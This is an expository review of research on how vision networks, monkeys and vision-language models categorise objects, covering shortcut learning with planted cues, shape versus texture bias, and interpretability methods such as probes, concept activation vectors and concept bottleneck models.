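Rotation changes an image's orientation and its ratio of width to height. To test whether these changes explained the effect, Boger and Firestone replaced each object with a solid blob, the shape a rubber band would make stretched around it. In the same 145 people, the advantage fell from 76 milliseconds with the original pictures to 2 with the blobs. Written names in place of pictures gave no advantage either, so the effect depends on seeing the objects and not only on thinking of their names.

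The blobs do not control for everything that rotation changes. A quarter turn makes every vertical line inside a picture horizontal, and the blobs have no internal lines. With only six pictures, the animals could by chance share an internal orientation that the objects lack. There is no particular reason to expect this, but testing more pictures would settle the question. Boger and Firestone point out that all their animals are natural and all their objects man-made, so the effect may depend on that distinction rather than on animacy. Testing rocks and trees, which are natural but inanimate, would distinguish the two explanations.

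The effect attributed to "animacy itself" could come from recognising body parts. When the picture looks like a dog, the viewer sees a muzzle and legs that are not apparent in the boot. Recognising these parts is more than responding to texture or curvature, but less than judging that the thing is alive.

Researchers applying this method to networks would need an extra control. Many filters in a convolutional network respond to edges at a particular angle, so rotating an image by a quarter turn changes the activations even in the earliest layers, although the pixels are the same. Rotating ordinary pictures by the same amount would show how much of any difference comes from rotation alone.

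### What monkeys can learn to sort

Another approach is to teach a category to an animal without language and see whether it can apply the rule to new cases. As with the network that sorted stars from moons, only new cases show which rule the learner has adopted. *Visual Categorization* (Wang, 2026) gives the example of a penguin, a bird that swims and cannot fly, which would show whether the animal had learned "bird versus fish" or "flies versus swims".

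Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A battery of image classification challenges reveals shared and distinct object categorization*, taught three macaques more than ten rules for sorting pictures into two categories. A monkey dragged each picture on a touchscreen into one of two boxes and got juice if it chose correctly. The monkeys reached about 90% accuracy at separating animate from inanimate things within four to six days. They also learned to separate natural from man-made things, and mammals from reptiles and amphibians.

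In larger tests of these three rules, the monkeys trained on 100 pictures and then sorted well over a thousand new ones with 75% to 93% accuracy. They did about as well on kinds of object absent from training. When the researchers instead assigned kinds of object to the boxes at random, the monkeys learned more slowly and did poorly on new pictures of the same kinds, so their success with the three rules did not come simply from memorising which things went where.

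Further tests removed likely cues. The monkeys could still sort silhouettes, cartoons and close-ups of animals without visible legs by animacy, and could still pick out mammals after the researchers distorted the fur, but they failed on texforms. Their successes make it unlikely that they relied on any single cue. However, each test left other cues in place, and a monkey that used faces, legs and fur together could pass all the tests these monkeys passed.

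The monkeys also learned to sort objects by real size, with anything bigger than a chair counting as big. An object's size in the picture didn't indicate its real size, so big and small things must differ in some other visible way. But the monkeys got only 46% to 64% right when separating things related to fire, such as lighters, from things related to water, such as taps. They did no better than chance when separating objects from Western culture, such as Easter eggs, from objects from Eastern culture, such as mooncakes. People sorted both sets almost perfectly.

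Networks trained only on images showed a similar pattern, scoring 53% to 75% on fire versus water and 46% to 60% on Western versus Eastern. CLIP did better, scoring above chance on both. Across all the tasks, the monkeys' pattern of successes and errors most resembled the image-only networks', while people's most resembled that of the vision-language models CLIP and SigLIP2.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that images already contain much of the structure of many object categories, which a visual system can learn to extract without other knowledge. This seems right for animacy and size, so a network's success at separating animals from objects, even unfamiliar ones, is weak evidence that it has learned more than visual cues. The cultural rule is a better test of knowledge that appearance does not supply, because Easter eggs and crowns look little alike.

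The comparison has limits. The monkeys had presumably never seen a mooncake, and each of the harder rules had only 90 to 120 training pictures. CLIP's advantage may come from its much larger and more varied set of training images as well as from the text. The network scores came from linear classifiers trained on activations for each task, so the scores show only which categories can be decoded from those activations.

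### How elegant is a grey jar?

Some properties, such as elegance, are less clear-cut than animacy. In *Do Vision-Language Models Agree on the Affective Qualities of Shape?*, Bux, Rios and colleagues (2026) tested whether six models, including CLIP, SigLIP2 and Qwen3-VL-Embedding, rank objects similarly by such qualities. They rendered 4,950 objects from ten categories, such as chairs, jars and cars, in plain grey from eight viewpoints. Removing colour, material and surface pattern left only form and shading for the models to use.

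These models represent words and pictures as lists of numbers in a common space. For each pair of opposites, such as "messy" and "elegant", the researchers subtracted the first word's list from the second's to get a direction. If $e_i$ is the representation of object $i$ and $d$ is that direction scaled to length 1, the object's score is $s_i = e_i \cdot d$. The researchers used each model's scores to rank the objects in a category, then measured agreement as the average rank correlation over the 15 pairs of models.

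| Type of adjective pair | Example | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric | tall–short | 0.44 |
| Affective or stylistic | elegant–messy | 0.36 |
| Unrelated to the objects | loud–quiet | 0.14 |
| Random directions, no words | none | 0.00 |

Agreement on the affective words was well above the unrelated baseline and a little below the geometric controls. Within the affective group, it ranged from 0.53 for minimalist–ornate to 0.14 for natural–artificial, which was no better than the baseline. Agreement on elegant–messy was 0.39. On the three affective pairs used for every category, the models agreed most about jars (0.51) and least about bookshelves (0.21).

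The models may agree on "elegant" because they all respond to some simpler property, such as slenderness. Bux and colleagues argue against this because the affective directions were nearly at right angles to the geometric ones. But two directions at a wide angle can still rank the same objects in the same order. The ordinary correlation between scores on directions $d_1$ and $d_2$ is

$$\frac{d_1^\top \Sigma\, d_2}{\sqrt{(d_1^\top \Sigma\, d_1)(d_2^\top \Sigma\, d_2)}}$$

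where $\Sigma$ records how the objects' representations vary together. If the jars differed only in slenderness, every direction that was at all sensitive to slenderness would rank them identically or in exact reverse, whatever the angle between the directions. The study's own results make this a real concern, since models agreed more on directions along which the objects varied most. Correlating the "elegant" scores directly with the "tall" and "thin" scores would be a better test.

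Agreement beyond what geometry explains would not show that the models share the human concept either. Nobody asked people to rank these objects, and Bux and colleagues say that their results do not establish a match with human judgement. The models may also have learned to associate slim vases with elegance from some of the same web pages, where sellers describe them that way. The baseline is weak evidence of such shared associations, because the six models agreed slightly on which grey chairs were loud even though the chairs make no sound.

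## Training networks with a planted cue

Nobody knows exactly how often fur texture or ear shape predicts the right label in ImageNet. If a network trained on it relies more on texture than on shape, the cause could be the network or the training images. Researchers can separate these causes by making the training data themselves. They correlate a *planted cue*, such as a colour or a watermark, with the label, train a network, and then test it on examples where the cue and the label are no longer correlated.

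In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) used a strict version of this test. They shuffled one cue among the test examples, so that it kept its usual values but no longer predicted the label. With two equally common labels, accuracy falls to 50% if the network depends entirely on the shuffled cue and stays the same if the network ignores it.

Accuracy alone could mislead, because a network may use a weaker cue that never changes its answers. Shuffling that cue would still change the scores behind the answers, so Shah and colleagues checked the scores too.

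### Networks prefer easier cues

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) made pictures of ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours. In some training sets, two of these properties predicted the label perfectly. For example, every triangle might be red. After training AlexNet and ResNet-50, they tested which properties linear probes could decode from the activations.

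When shape and colour both predicted the label, colour was almost perfectly decodable from AlexNet, but in some layers shape was less decodable than before training. When shape and texture both predicted it, shape was much more decodable than texture. The same order held in untrained networks, where colour was the most decodable, followed by shape and then texture. Convolutional networks therefore do not favour texture in every dataset, at least in their representations.

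Hermann and Lampinen trained a small network on strings of 32 binary digits to find out which of two cues it would use. Half of each string contained an easy cue that a weighted sum could extract, and the other half contained a hard cue that depended on how the digits combined. The hard cue matched the label 90% of the time, and they varied the reliability of the easy one. Even when the easy cue matched the label only 80% of the time, the network relied on it more than on the hard cue.

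A worked illustration with these percentages shows the cost of that preference. Suppose that there are 1,000 examples and that the two cues make errors independently:

| | Easy cue right | Easy cue wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cue right | 720 | 180 |
| Hard cue wrong | 80 | 20 |

A network that followed only the hard cue would get 900 cases right, and one that followed only the easy cue would get 800. The cues disagree in 260 cases, and the hard cue is right in 180 of them, so following the easy cue in those cases would not improve accuracy. The real network relied on the hard cue when the easy cue was unreliable, so it was able to learn the hard cue.

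This preference can also distort comparisons of activations. Hermann and Lampinen trained a network to report both cues, and its activations were very similar to those of a network trained on the easy cue alone. A similarity analysis like those used on animals and lookalikes could therefore miss a cue that a network represents and uses.

Shah and colleagues defined a cue's complexity as the smallest number of straight pieces in a boundary that separates the labels. One piece is enough if high values always mean one label and low values the other. If the labels alternate in five bands, the boundary needs four pieces. They trained networks on examples with one simple cue and many complex ones, each of which predicted the label perfectly. The networks relied entirely on the simple cue, and shuffling all the others did not change even the networks' scores. This held with 249 complex cues. Without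 the simple cue, the networks learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy.

The networks preferred the simple cue even when this reduced their accuracy. In another dataset, a network could reach at most 95% accuracy using the simple cue, but 100% using any one of the complex cues. The networks scored about 95% on new examples, and their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the simple cue. A search over four training settings, including the learning rate, did not help.

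Shah and colleagues also stacked a handwritten digit on top of a small photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks, including ResNet50, used only the digit, which was the easier cue, and shuffling the photographs had no effect. Yet GoogLeNet could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone. The networks may have recognised the digits by their shapes, or just by the larger number of white pixels in a zero, neither of which is a texture.

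Shah and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer learns to rely on the simple cue in a simplified dataset. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that such demonstrations used partly artificial data because researchers lacked a general, rigorous definition of a feature. Their paper supplies such a definition, but only for networks with one hidden layer. Networks' complete neglect of complex cues is therefore well established in these designed datasets, but less so in ordinary photographs.

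Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards the Difficulty for a Deep Neural Network to Learn Concepts of Different Complexities*, offer a possible explanation. They consider patterns that affect the output only when several parts of the input are all present, such as three image patches that together show a mouth. Random variation in any part disturbs the whole pattern. For the simplest term in their analysis, which has an average of 1, the variance for a pattern of $k$ parts is

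$$\left(1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}\right)^{k} - 1$$

Here $\sigma$ is the size of the random variation and $\tau$ is the change needed to erase one part. If $\sigma$ is half of $\tau$, the variance is about 0.95 for three parts and 8.3 for ten. An outline that spans many patches should therefore be harder to learn than a piece of fur that fits in one or two. Liu and colleagues warn that this kind of complexity differs from what people find difficult, since a large ball is no harder for them to recognise than a small one.

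### Predictive cues and available cues

A cue can also be easy to use because it is prominent. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a cue's *predictivity*, or how reliably it indicates the label, from its *availability*, or how easily a network can extract it. Each of their examples starts as two numbers, a shortcut cue $z_s$ and a more predictive "core" cue $z_c$. They turn these into a list of 100 input values:

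$$x = \alpha_s z_s w_s + \alpha_c z_c w_c$$

The lists $w_s$ and $w_c$ are fixed random directions, and $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_c$ set the strength of each cue. Raising $\alpha_s$ makes the shortcut more prominent but no more accurate.

Some reliance on the shortcut is sensible, because it carries information too. Hermann and colleagues therefore compare the network with the best possible classifier for the same data:

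$$\text{shortcut bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{network}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}$$

In this formula, reliance is how closely the answers follow the shortcut alone, minus how closely they follow the core cue alone.

When both cues were 90% predictive, networks favoured the more available one. They still relied too much on the shortcut when it was only 85% predictive but 64 times as strong, and this over-reliance was greater in deeper networks. Networks that could compute only weighted sums showed little bias, but adding one layer of nonlinear units produced the bias, so it does not come from the data alone.

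Hermann and colleagues then drew a circle and a square whose colours were the two cues, and varied the sizes of the shapes. ResNet-18 relied too much on the larger shape's colour, even when it was the less predictive cue. This supports the earlier objection to cue-conflict images in which the texture also covers the background.

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which used similar coloured and textured shapes, reports two influences besides size and complexity: a cue's position and the order in which a network learns its cues.

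### Changing the training pictures

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) first tested whether shape is harder than texture for these networks to learn. They used pictures of a large letter made from small copies of another letter, so both cues were letters and differed only in scale. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet did so with less data and training. This is further evidence that the architecture does not make texture bias unavoidable.

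Geirhos and colleagues had already shifted the preference from texture to shape by training networks on *stylized* images. They repainted ImageNet photographs in randomly chosen styles, which kept the objects' shapes but made texture useless for predicting the label. An ordinary ResNet-50 labels only about 8% of these images correctly. Training on them raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%.

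Hermann, Chen and Kornblith looked for milder changes. Standard training uses random crops that may contain as little as 8% of a photograph. Such a crop often cuts off most of an object's outline but keeps much of its texture, such as fur. When they trained ResNet-50 on central crops instead, its shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. They then kept the random crops and added other changes one after another. In the table, "named the shape" and "named the texture" refer to the cue-conflict images.

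| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Named the shape | Named the texture | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| With colour distortion, blur and noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| Also with crops of at least 64% | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| Also with more frequent changes and longer training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

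The network named the shape more than three times as often at the end, so the higher ratio did not come only from worse recognition of texture. But after the first set of changes, accuracy on sketches hardly changed, even though shape bias on conflict images rose by another 26 points.

In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) modelled network training on how human sight develops. Newborns see blurred images with weak colour and detect only strong contrast. The researchers combined measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 and applied the same limits to the training images, relaxing them as training went on. In one version, each pass through the data represented two months of life. They tested every network on full-quality images.

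An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on 1.5 million photographs had a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0%. One developmental version had a shape bias of 0.70 and was slightly more accurate, at 65.0%. Another reached 0.83 but lost 4.3 points of accuracy. The version designed to favour shape reached 0.90, which is within the human range. Lu and colleagues chose these versions after comparing shape bias and accuracy across many settings, so the highest score partly reflects that choice.

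When the researchers used the same levels of blur, contrast and colour in random order, the network chose the shape less often. Of the three limits, contrast had the largest effect on its own, giving a shape bias of 0.73, compared with 0.41 for blur alone and 0.85 for all three together. Lu and colleagues found that strong contrasts mainly preserve an object's overall structure, while weak ones carry more texture. Their method may therefore have worked much like stylization early in training, by making texture less available as a cue.

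They also tested the networks on pictures in which the elements of a scene together form a hidden shape. The version designed to favour shape, this time trained on ImageNet, identified the hidden shape in 36% of pictures, compared with 14% for a ResNet-50 trained on stylized images and 9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The most accurate developmental version reached only 16%, although its shape bias was about twice that of an ordinary network. A network with a high shape bias evidently cannot always identify a shape made of separate parts.

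### Can people find the planted cue?

When researchers know which cues a network uses, they can check whether a method for explaining networks reveals them. *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) did this with pictures of two imaginary animals made of blocks. "Peeky" has one pair of legs moved inwards, and "Stretchy" has them moved outwards. Within a narrow range of leg positions, the two animals were equally likely, and in that range the researchers made Stretchies more often red and Peekies more often blue. They also correlated block shape with leg position, but shape gave no extra help in telling the animals apart within that range. Background colour and posture were unrelated to the label.

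A network may not learn a planted cue, so Sixt and colleagues changed one property at a time and recorded the network's predictions. Changing the legs reversed 42% of the predictions, the animal's colour 7%, the block shape 4% and the background 3%. The last two figures are close, but changing the block shape moved the network's score in a fairly consistent direction, whereas changing the background moved it at random. The correct answer was therefore that legs, colour and block shape mattered to the network's predictions, and background and posture did not.

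The main study had 240 participants, of whom 192 remained after the researchers excluded copied answers and serious misunderstandings. Each participant saw one of three kinds of display and judged whether each property was relevant to the network:

- **Inputs and predictions:** 50 pictures sorted by the network's score.
- **Counterfactuals:** series of pictures altered step by step until the network's answer changed.
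- **Concepts:** groups of pictures with highlighted regions, based on patterns that a program found in the activations.

The table gives the share of correct judgements. Guessing would give 50%.

| Property | Inputs and predictions | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 86% | 100% | 46% |
| Animal's colour | 59% | 82% | 32% |
| Block shape | 93% | 90% | 32% |
| Background | 96% | 79% | 19% |
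| Posture | 70% | 71% | 32% |
| All five | 81% | 84% | 32% |

Showing only pictures with predictions worked far better than the concept display and about as well as counterfactuals, with an overall difference from counterfactuals that could easily be due to chance. Counterfactuals helped people find the colour cue, but they also changed the background very slightly, and some participants took this as a sign that the background mattered.

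Highlighting the animal in the concept display cannot show whether colour or block shape matters, because both occupy the same part of the picture. The patterns also correlated only weakly with the network's score, at between 0.21 and 0.34. The result is strong evidence against this display, but not against every method that uses concepts.

### Cues that nobody suspects

Sixt and colleagues gave their participants a list of properties to judge, but in practice someone checking a network may not know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested this situation in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training pictures of one class.

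To confirm that a network had learned the cue, they added it to pictures that the network did not already assign to the cue's class, and counted how often the network switched to that class. They called a network flawed if it switched more than 85% of the time, and normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every class and cue.

Several of the methods they tested produce heat maps, which mark the pixels that most affected an answer. When a hand X-ray contained the tag, the flawed network's heat maps usually marked it. But heat maps for normal networks, which did not use the tag, also tended to mark it. On X-rays without the tag, the maps gave little sign that anything was wrong. They also did not reliably reveal the blur, even when it was present.

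Adebayo and colleagues also tested a method based on concept activation vectors, which measures how strongly an output responds to a concept the user specifies. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers specified them, and gave fewer false alarms than the heat maps. It could not detect the blur, and checking other concepts did not reveal the planted cue.

They then asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some had been warned about possible misleading cues. People who saw only a flawed network's predictions gave it a median rating of 4, whether or not they had been warned. Each kind of explanation lowered the median to 3, the middle of the scale, among people who had not been warned. Only people who had both a warning and the concept scores clearly rejected the flawed network, with a median of 2.

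Predictions alone worked well for Sixt and colleagues but not here. The difference is probably due in part to their list of properties and their display, which let people compare 50 pictures and see how each property varied with the network's score. Looking at many inputs and outputs is useful when the pictures vary in the right way and the viewer knows what to compare.

### Finding and correcting the cue automatically

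*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared methods for finding and correcting such cues when data are scarce. Most of the datasets had 1,000 pictures for training and validation. In the most biased versions, the cue matched the label in 98% of pictures. That left only eight training pictures and two validation pictures for each of the two mismatched combinations of cue and label.

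An ordinary test drawn from the same data did not reveal that the network relied on the planted cue. In one task, the network had to judge the brightness of a small square, and the planted cue was the brightness of the background. It scored 97.5% on the validation pictures but only 51% on a test where all four combinations of square and background brightness were equally common, so it had learned almost nothing about the square. When the task was to recognise blond hair and the cue was the person's gender, the network averaged 73% over the four combinations. This fits the preference for easy cues, since gender is a more complex visual cue than brightness, but the tasks also differed in other ways.

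Many correction methods require knowing which pictures contain the cue. Delzer and Bender tried to find these pictures with Spectral Relevance Analysis, a program that groups pictures with similar heat maps. It consistently produced accurate groups only for the squares. For the blond-hair task, it sorted pictures by background colour instead of gender, and for a set of tissue slides, it picked out a black bar that appeared in a few images. Fully automatic grouping almost never worked, so they usually drew the groups by hand on a plot. They already knew which cue they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't could reproduce their results.

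Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation was the best correction method overall. It alters each training picture until the network's answer changes, then asks a teacher whether the true category has changed too. If only the misleading cue has changed, the method adds the altered picture to the training data with its original label. The added pictures supply rare combinations of category and cue that the data lack.

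The method gave the highest average accuracy over the four combinations in six of nine tests. For the squares, it raised the average from 51% to 94.5%. In one version of the tissue-slide task, however, accuracy in the worst group fell from 42% to 36%. The comparison partly favours the method because the teacher was a second network trained on data without the planted correlation, whereas in practice the teacher would have to be a human expert. Bender also helped to develop the method, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

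### Cues in medical images

Medical datasets can contain similar correlations by accident. Adebayo and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Marcus Badgeley and others in which a network trained to detect hip fractures relied on the type of X-ray scanner. When Badgeley's group chose test X-rays so that fractures were equally common across patient characteristics and hospital variables, including the scanner, the network did no better than chance. This is good evidence that the network had depended on those variables as a group, but the test did not isolate the effect of the scanner.

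Delzer and Bender studied slides of breast-cancer tissue from two hospitals, one with pinker images and the other with more purple ones. The colour difference was real, but they selected the slides so that colour agreed with the diagnosis 98% of the time. The network was 99% accurate on validation slides chosen in the same way, 55% accurate on a balanced test, and 9% accurate in its worst group. A network could come to rely on colour in the same way if one hospital mainly screened healthy people and the other mainly treated cancer patients, but the experiment does not show that any system in use has done so.

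Their ovarian tissue pictures already contained a misleading cue, follicle size, so none had to be planted. Pathologists classify a follicle, the structure that contains an egg cell, as resting or growing by its layers of surrounding cells. Growing follicles are usually larger, but size is not a valid criterion. Of 1,507 pictures, 776 showed small resting follicles and 459 showed large growing ones, while the two less typical combinations had 155 and 117. The network was 84.5% accurate overall but 48% accurate in the worst of these four groups.

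A low score in one group does not prove that the network used size, because the pictures in that group may be harder for anyone to classify. Small growing follicles, for example, may have only just begun to grow. But correction with the true size labels raised the worst group's accuracy to between 67% and 71%, depending on the method, so difficulty alone does not explain the low score. These figures are rough because the test set had only about 150 pictures. A more direct test would be to change a follicle's size in the picture while keeping its cell layers the same.

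## Probes and concept vectors

Researchers can also look for a cue inside a trained network, without retraining it or editing its pictures. To find out whether the ovarian tissue classifier represents follicle size, for example, they could record its activations for large and small follicles and use a probe to test whether the two groups differ. A concept vector represents the property as a direction in the network's activation space, so researchers can calculate how the output would respond to a small step in that direction.

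### Training a probe

To train a probe, researchers choose a layer, run the network on pictures that someone has labelled for the property, and record the activations. They then fit the probe to those activations, leaving the network itself unchanged. A linear probe computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot a + b)$$

Here $a$ is the list of activations, $w$ and $b$ are the numbers the probe learns, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability. If the probe is clearly more accurate on new pictures than always guessing the more common answer, the property is decodable from that layer.

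Probing a layer does not involve the layers after it, so a probe can decode a property that does not affect the network's output. Replacing the weights of those later layers with random numbers would make the network's answers useless but would not change the probe's accuracy.

A probe may also succeed by learning something that the network has not learned. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this with a *control task*. They gave every word in a vocabulary a random label, so that "cat" might always belong to group 7, and trained a probe to predict the label from a language model's activations. Because the labels are random, the probe can do well only by memorising each word's label. Hewitt and Liang defined *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. For parts of speech, flexible probes were about as accurate as linear ones but much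 less selective, because they were also good at memorising random labels. High selectivity suggests that the information comes from the network and not from the probe's own learning, though the network might still not use it.

In 2021, Abhilasha Ravichander, Yonatan Belinkov and Eduard Hovy tested whether probes can decode properties that a model does not need for its task. They trained language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences that all had the same value of a grammatical property, such as verb tense. The property could not help with the task, but probes could still decode it from the trained models. Much of the information came from the word representations that the models started with. In artificial tasks, probes even decoded properties that varied at random in the training data.

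The pictures used to test a probe can also affect its result. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a network to classify skin lesions, then probed it for an artificial microscope-lens mark that was absent from its training pictures. They added the mark to more and more of the melanoma pictures in the test set, which raised the correlation between mark and melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. The mark's share of the probes' total scores across nine artefacts and nine diagnoses rose to as much as 12%, although the network had not changed. The network's activations already distinguished melanomas from other lesions, so as the correlation rose, the probe could better predict the mark from the diagnosis.

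### Testing with concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a method that does take the later layers into account. (This is a different group from the one that built REFINED-BIAS.) They called it TCAV, for "testing with concept activation vectors". To test whether stripes matter to the label "zebra", a researcher would:

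1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures.
2. Run the network on both sets and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The vector $v$ at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the striped pictures, is the concept activation vector.
4. For each picture of a zebra, calculate how the "zebra" score would change if the activations moved slightly along $v$.
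5. Report the share of zebra pictures for which the score would rise.
6. Repeat with other sets of random pictures, typically 500 times, and test whether the average result differs from 0.5.

If $f(x)$ is the list of activations for picture $x$, and $h$ is the function by which the later layers turn activations into the "zebra" score, the fourth step calculates

$$S(x) = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v$$

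The gradient $\nabla h$ lists how strongly the score responds to a small change in each activation. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which $S(x)$ is positive.

An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that a layer has only two activations, which average (1, 1) for random pictures and (5, 4) for striped ones. The difference is (4, 3), which becomes $v = (0.8, 0.6)$ when scaled to length 1. A linear classifier would find about the same direction if both sets were equally spread out in every direction. Suppose also that a second set of random pictures gives a slightly different vector, (0.6, 0.8). For five pictures of zebras, the results might be:

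| Zebra picture | Gradient of the "zebra" score | $S$ with the first vector | $S$ with the second vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| B | (2, 1) | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| C | (1, 1) | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| D | (1, −1) | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| E | (0.5, −1) | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| **TCAV score** | | **0.8** | **0.6** |

With the first vector, picture D counts as much as picture A, although D's response is only a twelfth as large. With the second, D's small response changes sign, which lowers the score by 0.2. If the layer feeds directly into a final weighted sum, the gradient is the same for every picture, so the score can only be 0 or 1.

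The repetitions are necessary because any two sets of pictures will produce a vector, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues found that a "dotted" vector scored high for zebras in one layer of GoogLeNet but failed the significance test. The test is fairly easy to pass, though. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.52 over 500 runs would pass comfortably.

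To check TCAV against a known answer, Kim and colleagues wrote captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. They trained four networks on these pictures, varying how often the caption was correct, and tested how well each network did without captions. All four relied more on the picture than on the caption for cabs, but the balance varied for cucumbers. The TCAV scores closely matched these results. By contrast, 50 people who looked at heat maps of influential pixels identified the more important cue 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

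Unlike a probe, TCAV tests whether the network uses a concept, because $S(x)$ depends on the layers that compute the output. The test is limited because the derivative describes the effect of a very small step along $v$, not the effect of removing the stripes, and the altered activations may not match those of any real picture. The direction $v$ may also represent more than stripes, so the result may not be specific to them.

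### How other cues get into the vector

Suppose that in the invented example the first activation responds to stripes and the second to grass, and that most of the striped pictures show animals on grassland. If the "zebra" score depends only on grass, its gradient is (0, 1) for every picture. With $v = (0.8, 0.6)$, $S$ is then 0.6 for every zebra, so stripes get a perfect TCAV score even though they have no effect on the "zebra" score. If grass were equally common in the striped and random pictures, $v$ would be (1, 0) and $S$ would be zero. New random pictures from the same source would not correct the error, because grass would still be more common in the striped pictures.

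Kim and colleagues made a concept vector from pictures of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes by their similarity to it. The three most similar pictures showed pinstripes, probably because executives often wear suits.

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, studied this problem in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled for 40 attributes. The vectors for "beard" and "necktie" point in similar directions, because both are common in photographs of men. This can happen even if the network represents the two separately. Suppose that a beard adds $u_b$ to the activations and a necktie adds $u_n$, and that these directions have length 1 and are at right angles. Let $d$ be the difference between the share of bearded people who wear neckties and the share of other people who do. Subtracting the average activations for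 people without beards from those for people with beards gives

$$v_{\text{beard}} = u_b + d\,u_n$$

If beards and neckties are equally common, the necktie vector is $u_n + d\,u_b$. The cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 0 at right angles and 1 when they point the same way, is then

$$\cos(v_{\text{beard}}, v_{\text{necktie}}) = \frac{2d}{1+d^2}$$

For example, if 60% of bearded people and 10% of others wore neckties, $d$ would be 0.5 and the cosine would be 0.8, with the overlap coming entirely from the photographs.

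Different sets of pictures can give different vectors for the same concept in the same network. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues made vectors for 32 concepts in a scene-recognition network, using two sets of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. The vectors from both sets separated pictures with and without the concept reasonably well, but the average cosine between the two vectors for the same concept was only about 0.08. For "ceiling", which was easy to decode in both sets, the cosine was still only 0.27.

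In a space with hundreds of dimensions, many directions can separate the same two groups of pictures, so two good classifiers may have very different vectors. This has little effect on predicting the concept but a large effect on TCAV, which multiplies the gradient by the vector itself. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences between the Pascal and ADE20k collections are responsible. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12% of the Pascal pictures and 0.5% of the ADE20k ones. They recommend using pictures similar to those the network was trained on.

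Networks may not build their answers from the concepts that researchers test. For example, one method explained "bathroom" in terms of toilets, showers, countertops, bathtubs and screen doors, but all five were harder to predict from a network's activations than "bathroom" was. A network seems unlikely to recognise bathrooms by first recognising things that it represents less clearly. This argument is only suggestive, since small objects may be hard to predict for other reasons, and several weak clues can add up to a confident answer.

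A concept vector also depends on the pictures chosen to lack the concept. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, analysed vectors made by subtracting average activations, as in the examples above. If the average is $\mu_1$ for the non-concept pictures and $\mu_2$ for the concept pictures, the expected vector is $\mu_2 - \mu_1$, so shifting $\mu_1$ moves the vector by the same amount in the opposite direction. They used this dependence to design an attack that pushes the TCAV scores of chosen classes towards 0 or 1, and demonstrated it on a ResNet-18. The attack works on activations, so it does not show that real photographs could be found with the same effect. Schnoor and colleagues present it as a worst case and leave it to later work to measure the problem in ordinary use.

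### Reporting a bill that is not there

A *concept bottleneck model* learns during training to predict named concepts, such as the colour and shape of a bird's bill, and to choose a label using only those predictions. The label may still not depend on the concepts themselves, because the model may predict the bill's colour and shape from something other than the bill.

In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher removed the bill from a photograph of a bird. The model still confidently predicted three properties of the bill, including that it was black. After they removed the whole head, it still predicted two of the three. These predictions are poor evidence that the model detected a bill, though they are not unreasonable, since someone who recognised the species could also guess the colour of a hidden bill. The study shows this for a single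 picture and gives no such figures for all the birds.

In a larger test, Heidemann and colleagues generated pictures of simple solids and controlled how often shapes appeared together. When a ring and an icosphere (a nearly round solid) always appeared together in training, the model recognised rings on their own with 99.5% accuracy but icospheres with only 43.1%. It had learned the easier shape and used it to predict the other, just as networks with planted cues neglected the harder cue. When the correlation was 0.89 and the model was trained on half the data, an ordinary test with the same correlation did not reveal the problem, but removing the icospheres from the pictures did.

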